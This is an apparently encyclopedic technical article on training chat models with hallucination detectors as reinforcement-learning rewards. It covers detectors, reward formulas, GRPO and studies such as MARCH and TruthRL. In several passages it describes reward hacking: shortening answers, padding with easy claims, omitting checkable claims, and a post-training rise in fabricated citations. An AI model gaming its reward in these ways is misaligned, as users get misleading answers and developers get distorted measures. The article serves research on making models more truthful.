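# Using hallucination detectors as reward signals when training chat models

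## Hallucinations, detectors and reinforcement learning

A hallucination is a statement in a chat model's answer that is false or not supported by the evidence it should rest on. A hallucination detector is any automatic system that labels such statements, whether it works on single claims, spans of text or whole answers. Researchers first built detectors to measure hallucination, but since about 2023 they have also used them to train models. They convert the detector's labels into a reward, a number attached to each answer, and apply reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The chat model then produces fewer statements that the detector flags, but it is harder to tell how many fewer false statements it produces, because detectors make mistakes that training can exploit.

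### False statements and unsupported ones

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

The other kind of error is a claim that the source document doesn't support. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) includes a machine-written summary of a news article in which a company's operating profits fall "for the second year in a row". The article mentions only a recent decline and a warning from the year before. The summary may be true, but nothing in the article supports it.

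Factuality is agreement with the world, while faithfulness, or grounding, is support from the documents or tool results that the model was given. A sentence can have one without the other, and *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) labels them separately. A sentence that accurately repeats an outdated source is faithful but incorrect, and one that adds sound general knowledge missing from the source is unfaithful but correct. A detector that only compares answers with documents will therefore pass any error that an answer repeats from them.

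Detectors often check an answer claim by claim, where a claim is a single checkable statement extracted from the answer, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello". Precision is the share of an answer's claims that have support, and coverage is the share of the needed information that the answer contains. A one-sentence biography can have perfect precision and almost no coverage. Abstention, meaning a reply of "I don't know" or a refusal to answer, is the extreme case because it contains no false claims and no information.

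Detectors include small classifiers, LLM judges (language models prompted or trained to grade another model's answer), and probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activations and predict, for instance, whether a claim is false). A detector's true-positive rate is the share of hallucinated claims it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of sound claims it flags.

### Why ordinary training leaves hallucinations in place

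Chat models are trained in two stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and post-training turns the result into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues find a source of hallucination in each stage.

Their argument about pretraining compares writing statements with judging them. Any language model doubles as a classifier of valid statements: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If this classifier is often wrong, the model must also generate errors often. Their bound is

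err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

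The classifier seldom gets spelling wrong because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and a model that never saw the right one cannot tell them apart. In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, one should expect a freshly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Cleaner data would not remove the problem, since the proof assumes data without errors.

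The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished chat model. A system that answered only from a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Post-training could in principle move a model partway toward this behavior, and Kalai and colleagues blame common scoring practice for why it doesn't move models further. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better on average even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they surveyed give no credit for abstaining.

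*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) adds an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower than o4-mini's.

Their remedy is to penalize errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1−p)·t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

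This argument is about tests, which affect training partly because developers use test scores to choose data and methods. But a reward is also a scoring rule, so the argument applies to it directly. Rewarding only correct answers favours guessing, and a detector can counter this by adding a penalty for wrong answers.

Some experimental evidence supports the incentive account. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that a medical model trained only on whether its final answers were correct became steadily less faithful to its retrieved evidence as its accuracy rose. Adding a faithfulness reward made both rise together. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open-weight models on 900 questions and found that the rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models. That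 fits the incentive account, but instruction-following could also explain it, and proving the account would require varying the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do.

### One step of reinforcement learning

The model being trained is called the policy. Much recent work trains it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning.

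The trainer draws a prompt, and the policy randomly samples a group of different answers to it. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. A scoring system then gives each answer a reward. A hallucination detector can be used in this step without changing the rest of the procedure. It labels the claims in each answer, and a formula turns the labels into the reward.

Next, the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

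A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The result, A_i, is the answer's advantage. If four answers receive rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly +1.3, +0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. The update then adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the first two answers more probable and those of the last two less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory.

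The last component is the KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model's output probabilities move away from the starting model's. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.) The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure. If nothing limits how far the model can change, it can find odd kinds of text that the detector happens to score well. The penalty is large for such text if the starting model would hardly ever have written it. It protects much less against tricks that the starting model already uses fairly often, such as giving a shorter answer.

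GRPO learns from differences in score between answers in the same group. If all the answers receive the same score, every advantage is zero and, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out, the group adds almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. A policy that invents a birthday in all 64 samples and earns zero each time learns nothing from that prompt. Training can reinforce an abstention only if one appears among the samples.

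In the basic form of GRPO, every token receives the advantage of the whole answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) points out that this makes a well-grounded sentence less likely if it appears in a low-reward answer, and an empty sentence more likely if it appears in a high-reward one. Some methods address this with detectors that check single claims or sentences, using the results to assign credit sentence by sentence.

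### Training with a detector and filtering with one

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and run the detector on its answers after release, to block the answers it flags, attach a warning to them or keep statistics. Many detectors suit this use. For example, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) estimates how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer, rather than its wording, and uses the estimate to detect arbitrary, incorrect answers.

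Kalai and colleagues tried a simple filter in their 2026 paper. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the filter returned the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. Across four frontier models, the filter cut errors but also removed some correct answers.

A filter has to run on every question users ask, for as long as the product exists. If the detector is used for training instead, it stops running when training ends, and the released model answers at its usual speed. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) also argue in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* that correcting an answer afterwards doesn't change how the model uses its own knowledge, so the model will keep making the same errors.

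A detector's mistakes are more stable, however, when it is used as a filter than when it is used as a training reward. If a filter misses a fifth of false claims today, it should miss about a fifth tomorrow, provided the questions stay similar. Training rewards whatever the detector lets through, so the kinds of falsehood it misses can become more common. A low flag rate from that same detector is then weak evidence of a low hallucination rate, and a separate check is needed. A developer can use detectors for both filtering and training, ideally a different one for each.

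### History: the first detector rewards

The idea developed in work on summarization. In 2023 Roit and colleagues used an entailment classifier, a model that judges whether one text follows from another, to train a summarizer. The reward combined the classifier's log-probability that the article entails the summary with a KL term. Human raters found 27.3% of summaries fully attributable to the article before this training and 56.6% after it. The average summary also shrank from 21.7 tokens to 17.7, and the summaries took more of their words from the article. A version with a heavier KL weight and less random sampling stayed closer to the original length, at 20.1 tokens, but only 39.0% of its summaries were fully attributable. Roit and colleagues had warned that a reward based on entailment alone could lead to copying or to uninformative summaries, and these results show a mild form of both.

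Later that year Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, moved to open-ended answers. They sampled several answers per prompt, had software check the claims against Wikipedia, and marked the answer with the larger share of supported claims as the better of each pair. They then trained the model with direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of ranked pairs. At 7 billion parameters, the trained model's factual error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already described a similar method for a released model. GPT-4 listed the hallucinations in one of its own responses, rewrote the response without them and checked the rewrite. If the check found no hallucinations, the original and the rewrite became a comparison pair in the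 reward model's training data, so the detector influenced the reward indirectly. OpenAI also used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as not factual.

### The move to online training

Tian and colleagues trained offline, on answers collected in advance. In online training, the detector scores new answers from the current policy at every step, so the feedback reflects the model as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared online and offline versions of one simple method on mathematics and found that they performed about equally early in training, but the online version was clearly ahead later. Online training was harder to apply to factuality because extracting claims from a long answer and searching the web for evidence on each takes far longer than checking a mathematical answer.

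In 2024, Wen and colleagues used an online method in which the policy itself extracted the claims and checked them against reference documents. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes its own recipe as the first online one for long-form factuality, which the earlier work makes doubtful. Online methods became common in 2025 and 2026. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a fact checklist prepared beforehand and a trained truthfulness model instead of live searches. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) and *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applied detectors to the sentences of a model's reasoning and also rewarded the final answer. By November 2026 the method had reached commercial customer support, where *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports claim-level rewards for an agent that was then tested online with real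 customers.

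## What detectors check, what they cost and how often they err

Detectors differ mainly in what they compare an answer with. Fact-checkers search the web or an encyclopedia for evidence on each claim. Other detectors use only the documents supplied to the chat model and either judge whole claims or mark the unsupported words. Rule-based checks look up one narrow fact in a database, such as whether a cited paper exists. Probes use no outside text.

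Researchers usually score a detector by its recall, which is the true-positive rate, and its precision, which is the share of its flags that are right. "Flag precision" is a clearer name for the second measure, because answers have a precision too. F1 is the harmonic mean of flag precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Many benchmarks report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label ("supported" and "unsupported"). A detector that accepts everything gets a poor macro-F1 even when nearly all the claims are sound.

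### Fact-checkers that search for evidence

FActScore, from 2023, introduced a method that later detectors adapted. A language model breaks a biography into short facts, a retriever fetches passages from Wikipedia, and a model marks each fact as supported or not. SAFE, from 2024, searches the web instead, and adds steps that rewrite vague references such as "he" and drop facts irrelevant to the question. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only verifiable claims, which are statements about events or states that a reliable source could confirm or refute. It skips opinions, advice and hypotheticals. It then uses each extracted claim as a Google query, and a model checks whether the results support the claim.

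Checking each claim against search results is slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) calculates that VeriScore needs about 60 calls and 100 seconds to check a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims: 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verification model. A GRPO group of 64 such answers would need more than 3,800 calls for a single prompt.

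*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports paying $149.82 for 27,751 detector verdicts on claims from medical answers, or about half a cent each, not counting retrieval. Human checking costs over a thousand times as much. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), Niwa, Yamada and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professionals to read up to ten candidate pages and label the claim.

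Newer systems make fewer calls by handling claims together. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence, then has an 8-billion-parameter model extract and label all the claims in one pass. It runs 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores for individual answers correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's. The two agree less closely on single claims. Of the claims that VeriScore found, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same label and about 18% a different one, and it missed 15%. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to group related claims, search only when its confidence is low, and reuse the results for the rest of the group.

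Zheng and colleagues also compared their system with earlier ones, including FIRE, which keeps searching for evidence on a claim until it can reach a verdict. The accuracy figures here come from FaStFact-Bench, a human-labeled test set.

| System | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 62.1 | 34% |
| FIRE | 38 | 69.3 | 52% |
| FActScore | 36 | 64.6 | 53% |
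| VeriScore | 19 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 65.0 | 64% |
| EAVer (8B) | 3 | 74.1 | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 58% |

Even the best of these systems miss more than a third of unsupported claims. More searching doesn't seem to help much. SAFE runs the most searches but flags the fewest claims, and Claude Opus 4.8 has a higher macro-F1 than every older pipeline without searching. The quality of the model that reads the evidence probably matters more. Before Zheng and colleagues trained it to make EAVer, Qwen3-8B flagged only about 10% of unsupported claims.

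*DeepFact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the harder claims in long research reports. The best traditional pipeline was right on 58.5% of them. GPT-Researcher, an agent that reads sources at length, reached 69.1% at $0.18 per claim. Deeper search raised its cost to $0.28 per claim without improving accuracy, which was 68.3%. DeepFact's own agent, which asks targeted questions about technical details, reached 83.4%.

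### One answer, step by step

Suppose a user asks when George Orwell wrote the novel *1984*, and the chat model replies, "Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949. He typed the final draft on the Scottish island of Jura. It is his most gripping book." The date is wrong, because Orwell wrote the book in 1948 and it came out in 1949. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* gives this error as an example. The detail about Jura is true, and the last sentence is an opinion.

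A good extractor returns three claims: that Orwell wrote *1984*, that Orwell wrote *1984* in 1949, and that Orwell typed the final draft of *1984* on Jura. It replaces "he" with a name and drops the opinion. A worse one might leave "he" in place, which makes the claim useless as a search query, or keep the opinion, which no source can settle. Extraction also varies between runs. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half. Two of the researchers also checked 300 extracted claims by hand, and both judged that 24 of these were not claims at all.

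VeriScore then searches the web for evidence on each claim. The query about the date returns pages containing "published in 1949". The query about Jura may return short snippets that never mention the typing, and VeriScore labels a true claim without evidence "unsupported", the same label it gives a false one. The score therefore depends heavily on the source. When Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, measured precision fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the models changed.

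Checking a claim is harder when the model must also find the relevant passage. Niwa and colleagues tested six models on claims from answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. When the models received the exact passage that settled each claim, their macro-F1 scores were between 69 and 77. When they had to find it among up to ten pages, the scores fell to between 46 and 71. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost some accuracy from reading a full page instead of a passage, but almost none from choosing among pages. The four smaller open models lost more from choosing among pages.

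In the last step, the checker decides whether the evidence supports the claim. A careless model can read "published in 1949" and accept that Orwell wrote the book in 1949. Showing the checker the whole answer can help it work out what a claim refers to, but can also make its verdicts worse. When Niwa and colleagues did this, the four open models they tested used the surrounding answer as evidence. One of them, LLM-jp-4, labelled 93% of claims "supported", up from 54%, despite an instruction to judge only the claim itself. The two commercial models changed much less. All six models were also less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details, by roughly 4 to 12 percentage points.

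In the Orwell example, the pipeline has accepted the right author and the wrong date, and rejected the true detail about Jura. It gives the answer a precision of two thirds, which is correct because two of the three claims are true. The two mistakes cancel in the average, but they would not cancel in a reward that acts on single claims.

It is unclear whether detectors more often reject true claims or accept unsupported ones. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, counting the cases where both annotators agreed. That suggests a strict checker that flags many true claims. The comparison by Zheng and colleagues suggests a lenient one that passes half of all unsupported claims. The two tests used different answers and reference labels, so a developer should probably audit the detector on the answers it will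 score before relying on either result.

VeriScore also does not check relevance. If the answer had added that Jura lies off the west coast of Scotland, that would have counted as another supported claim. When Amatya and colleagues removed off-topic claims, the precision of models that write long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions. These drops are upper bounds, because only 55% of the removed claims were actually off-topic.

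### Judges that compare an answer with supplied documents

When the chat model answers from given documents, the detector doesn't need to search for evidence. It checks whether the documents support a claim, which takes one model call. This check can be quite accurate. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) used a language model to compare the claims in Google's AI-written search summaries with the pages they cited. The model's verdict matched the human label in 98 of 100 cases, and in the other two it rated the claim as better supported than the human did.

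Small models can detect hallucinations if they are trained to. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 28,000 examples with explanations written by a larger model. It then applied GRPO with rewards for the right verdict, the right format and a useful explanation. An explanation counted as useful if an untrained Llama model reached the right verdict after receiving it.

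Across 12 test sets, FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 56.3 for the untrained model, 82.1 for OpenAI's o3 and 86.1 for GPT-5.2. Its 0.3-point lead over GPT-5.2 is best treated as a tie. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of the benchmarks because earlier researchers had found that 6.6% of the original examples had wrong labels and 9.1% were ambiguous. Checking 1,200 examples cost about $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, and this difference matters more here than the difference in accuracy.

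A judge of this kind can still fail on answers that rightly decline to say something. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested three-part questions for which the reference material usually covered only some parts. For example, a student might ask whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires and whether an average of 70% is enough, when the material covers only the first two points. A good reply answers those two and says it cannot answer the third.

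Mohammadi labelled 20 replies by hand and also scored them with RAGAS faithfulness, a standard metric that computes the share of a reply's statements that the supplied text supports. RAGAS scored every reply below the maximum, including the five that Mohammadi considered clean, and no cutoff separated the good replies from the bad. It counted advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and the statement "I don't have that information" as unsupported. This is reasonable for a measure of whether a reply stays within its source, but using it as a reward would penalize abstentions that a developer wants.

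In the same pilot, which model looked better depended on the judge. Mohammadi had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answer the questions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku handled 54% of question parts correctly and Llama 44%, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the same replies scored 30% for Haiku and 32% for Llama.

When Sonnet judged instead of Haiku, the share of covered parts that a reply answered but with something unsupported added rose from 25% to 56% for Haiku's replies and from 26% to 41% for Llama's. Haiku's leniency as a judge may partly reflect favouritism toward its own answers, but it was lenient toward Llama's too, so most of the leniency was probably general. Many of the disputed cases involved slight exaggeration. In one, the material said that many job sites prohibit bots, but the reply gave a flat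 "no". The pilot had only 30 cases, one human labeller and two judges from the same company, so it shows that such reversals can happen but not how often they do.

### Detectors that mark the unsupported words

A span detector takes the source text and the answer, and returns the exact words that the source doesn't support. It checks the whole answer in one call instead of making a separate call for each claim. Its score depends on how many of the characters it marks were also marked by a human annotator. If it marks 40 characters, and 20 of them are among the 25 that the annotator marked, its precision is 50%, its recall is 80% and its F1 is about 62%.

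In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a detector that marks hallucinated spans, a method they named RL4HS. They had found that letting a model reason before it marked spans hardly improved a single attempt, but when they sampled many attempts, the best one was much better with reasoning than without. The model could already produce better answers by reasoning, and training could make it do so more reliably. They trained it with GRPO and used the F1 score of the marked spans as the reward. When an answer contained no hallucinations, the detector earned the full reward of 1 by returning an empty list.

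That last rule pushed the detector toward finding nothing, and its recall fell. Returning an empty list is easy, while finding the exact words of a hallucination is hard and small errors lose a lot of reward. A smaller reward for correct empty lists would not have helped, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the scaling. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantage, after the division, for all answers without hallucinations. In the 7-billion-parameter version, this change raised average recall from 47.3% to 51.2% but lowered flag precision by two points.

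They tested the detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of machine-written summaries, answers and descriptions in which people marked the unsupported spans. These are averages over the three tasks:

| Detector | Flag precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30.0 | 71.2 | 42.2 |
| o3 | 43.2 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, supervised training only | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| RL4HS, 7B | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
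| RL4HS, 14B | 61.3 | 56.1 | 58.3 |

GPT-5 found more of the hallucinated text than RL4HS did, but 70% of what it marked lay outside the annotators' spans. The best detector still left 44% of the hallucinated text unmarked. Part of RL4HS's advantage may come from learning where these annotators drew their boundaries, since its training examples came from the same collection. Su and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the 7B detector on a task left out of its training, where it still beat several general reasoning models, including the larger QwQ-32B. They didn't test it on a different collection.

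One of Su and colleagues' examples is a description of a restaurant in Santa Barbara, written from a business listing and some reviews. The description mentions "catering services", which the listing does not. Before training, the model found no hallucination. Afterwards it marked exactly those two words. Su and colleagues see systematic checking in its reasoning, but the reasoning they print is less convincing than the flag, because it is rather muddled and includes speculation that the phrase might be a typing error.

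### Rules and probes

A program can catch some hallucinations without a language model. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal built one that checks whether a cited paper exists. If the reference includes a DOI, the standard identifier for publications, the program looks it up in the CrossRef database and compares the titles. Otherwise it searches CrossRef and OpenAlex, another index, by title and author. It scores each candidate mainly on how similar the title is, gives less weight to the authors, year and journal, and accepts the reference if the best match is close enough. Each check takes a few database queries, and the program stores the results so that repeated references need no new ones.

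On a test set of 47 references, the program accepted no fake ones and wrongly rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. The first result is weaker than it sounds because the program rejected only 12 references in total, so the set contained at most 12 fakes. The larger limitation is that the program accepts real papers on unrelated subjects.

Probes need no search and add very little computation, because they read activations that the model computes anyway. But someone must first label claims to train them on, by hand or with a slower detector.

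### Why a faithful statement can be wrong

A statement can be faithful to a document and still be wrong because the document is outdated. Niwa and colleagues found that the answers to 46% of their questions could change over time, so they tied each label to a date.

*From Faithfulness to Correctness* describes a reward model, a model trained to score answers, that is designed to assess faithfulness and correctness separately. For each sentence, it first labels whether the documents support it, then generates reasoning about what this implies, and finally labels whether the sentence is correct, using what it learned in training as well as the documents. In the Orwell case, it should distinguish the publication date from the writing date. A strict document judge should do this too, so an outdated source better illustrates the difference between faithfulness and correctness. The training data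 came from Tencent's search engine and contained about 93,000 sentences. One annotator labelled each sentence for faithfulness, and another then checked its correctness using web searches and reference works.

Detecting incorrect sentences was very hard. The full model reached an F1 of 34.5 on them, while a model trained only on correctness labels reached 31.9. Only about 12% of the test sentences were incorrect, which made errors easy to miss. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone lowered the F1 from its level after supervised training, and the score improved only when the developers added an extra reward for catching errors. RL4HS needed a similar correction because, in both cases, a detector trained mostly on error-free text drifted toward labeling everything error-free.

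### How reliable the human labels are

All of these accuracy figures are calculated as if the human labels were correct. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested that assumption on four collections of summaries. Under the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. But most collections have a single human label for each whole summary, and a busy annotator might approve a summary that is mostly right.

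Zhang and colleagues had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined the verdicts in two ways. Taking the minimum applies the strict rule, under which one bad sentence fails the summary, while taking the mean gives partial credit. The human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. The judges made mistakes, disagreeing with a human annotator on 10% to 29% of sentences depending on the judge and the collection, so Zhang and colleagues also derived the highest error rate their test could tolerate, and all five judges stayed below it.

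The researchers then looked for summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the approved summaries, depending on the collection. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. The sample is small, but it suggests that people approved a fair number of summaries containing errors. A detector that catches these errors loses points on a benchmark that uses these labels, and a detector trained on the labels may learn to overlook the errors.

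People also disagree when they judge single claims. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on 78% of claims, while VeriScore's verdicts matched their final consensus on 84%. Narrower tasks give more consistent labels. Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators a sample of 50 claims, each with the passage that had settled it, and both annotators chose the original label for 94% of them.

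## Turning detector verdicts into a reward

Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, so a formula has to convert the detector's labels into numbers. The choice of formula matters even when every label is right, because different formulas favor different answers to the same question. Some favor short answers, for instance, and many give a model no incentive to answer "I don't know."

### Two ways to score a whole answer

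Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the detector labels as supported. The simplest reward is the share of claims supported:

r = S / T

This is the answer's precision as the detector measures it. A policy can raise it by getting more claims right, adding easy claims to dilute its errors, or leaving out the claims it is least likely to get right.

An all-or-nothing reward gives credit only if the detector flags nothing:

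r = 1 if S = T, and 0 otherwise

If an answer earns the reward only when every claim passes the detector, padding doesn't help, since extra true claims can't make up for a false one. But this reward favors short answers more strongly than one based on the share of claims supported. Suppose each claim has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others. An answer with two claims then earns the reward about 90% of the time and an answer with ten claims about 60% of the time, while the expected share supported is 95% for both.

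GRPO turns these rewards into advantages by comparing answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy samples four answers, one with two claims and three with ten claims each:

| Claims flagged | Share supported | Advantage | All-or-nothing reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 1.0 | +1.07 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.9 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.5 | −1.60 | 0 | −0.58 |

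Under the share rule, the average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.187, so the top answer's advantage is (1.0 − 0.8) / 0.187, or 1.07. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433.

The two-claim answer gets the highest reward under both rules, although the answer below it contains nine supported claims. If short answers score highest on many prompts, the policy will learn to write shorter answers. The all-or-nothing rule also penalizes the answer with one flagged claim as much as the answer with five. If that one flag is a false positive, training will make an answer with no errors less likely.

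A small change to the share rule alters the ranking. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* divides the number of supported claims by one more than the total number of claims, S/(1+T), to avoid division by zero when an answer has no claims. Amatya and colleagues point out that, at the same precision, an answer with more claims now scores higher. In the example, the two-claim answer scores 0.67, which is the group's average, so its advantage is zero. The answer with nine supported claims ranks first, with an advantage of +1.13. Developers often also add separate terms for coverage or helpfulness. *From Refuse to Richness*, a 2026 paper on long answers, found that strict grounding rewards made answers safer but thinner, and that combining several terms without an all-or-nothing gate gave the best trade-off.

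### MARCH: checking an answer without reading it

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, combines an all-or-nothing reward with an unusual detector. One model plays three roles, each with its own prompt. The Solver reads a question and some retrieved documents and writes an answer. The Proposer breaks that answer into claims and rewrites each one as a short question, together with the reply that the answer implies. The Checker receives only the documents and the questions. It answers each question several times, and the majority reply counts. The reward is 0 if the majority reply to every question matches the one implied by the original answer, and −1 if any differs.

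In the earlier example about Orwell, the Proposer might write "In what year did Orwell write *1984*?" with the reply "1949". If the documents give the date of writing, the Checker should reply "1948". Because of this mismatch, the whole answer would receive no reward, even if every other claim in it were true.

MARCH withholds the original answer from the Checker because a judge that reads an answer tends to approve it, as Niwa and colleagues found with four open models. It needs only questions and documents, not human labels or reference answers. In practice it mainly checks numbers, which are easy to compare. Because the same model writes and checks the answer, an error goes undetected if the model misreads a passage the same way both times. An answer with no checkable claims can't produce a mismatch either, so the model could hack the reward by leaving such claims out.

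Li, Zhang and colleagues compared this zero-tolerance reward with an error-rate reward, −N_err/N_total, in which N_err is the number of mismatched claims and N_total the number of all claims. This is the share supported minus one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on 9,000 questions that require combining several documents, and averaged its scores on seven tests:

| Reward | Training only the Solver | Training Solver and Checker |
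|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 51.93 | 55.46 |
| Zero tolerance | 59.00 | 61.25 |

Both rewards raised the average above the untrained model's 39.77, and zero tolerance raised it more than the error rate did. When only the Solver was trained, most of the difference between them came from the four faithfulness tests, where zero tolerance averaged about 80 and the error rate about 69. On the three question-answering tests, zero tolerance averaged 31.6 and the error rate 29.1.

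The base average includes a score of 28.67 for writing descriptions from data, but the paper elsewhere reports 48.67 for the same model and task. With the higher score, the base average would be 42.6, and the error-rate reward would have improved that task by less than one point when only the Solver was trained. The researchers also picked each model's best checkpoint by its average on the test benchmarks, which probably inflates the scores of every trained version.

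Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the reward values for success and failure also mattered. When the Solver and the Checker were both trained on biomedical questions, rewards of 0 for success and −1 for failure led to an average of 59.06, compared with 50.42 for rewards of 1 and 0. The two scales would be equivalent under GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes any constant. But MARCH uses PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward. They suggest that clean answers are too rare early in training for the model to learn much from a reward of 1. Another possibility is that the second network had too little time to adjust, since one pass through the biomedical data takes only about 150 batches.

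### Conflicting evidence on strictness

A comparison under GRPO mostly favored the share rule. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on three datasets under each rule. The share rule produced more hallucination-free answers in four of the six combinations of model and dataset, and more informative answers in five. With the 8-billion-parameter model on RAGTruth, for example, 92.0% of answers were hallucination-free under the share rule and 89.8% under the all-or-nothing rule. Informativeness scores were 73.8 and 55.6, respectively.

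One likely reason is that the all-or-nothing rule gives no training signal when every answer in a group contains an error, because they all score zero. The share rule can still score an answer with one error higher than an answer with five. This matters most where errors are common. On a set of financial questions, more than three quarters of the hallucinations came from groups in which at least five of the eight answers contained a hallucination.

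But the results differed when a separate judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared each trained model's answers with those of a third method, described below. In three of four settings, the model trained with the all-or-nothing rule won more of these comparisons than the model trained with the share rule. The two papers also differ in algorithm, detector and data, so it remains unclear which rule is better in general. A developer who wants long answers has more reason to start with the share rule, because it gives partial credit to an answer that is mostly right.

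### A separate score for abstaining

Neither rule says what an abstention should earn. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, studied this for questions with short answers, where a verifier can label the whole reply as correct, incorrect or abstaining. Their binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Their three-valued reward separates the two kinds of failure:

r = +1 if correct, 0 if abstaining, −1 if incorrect

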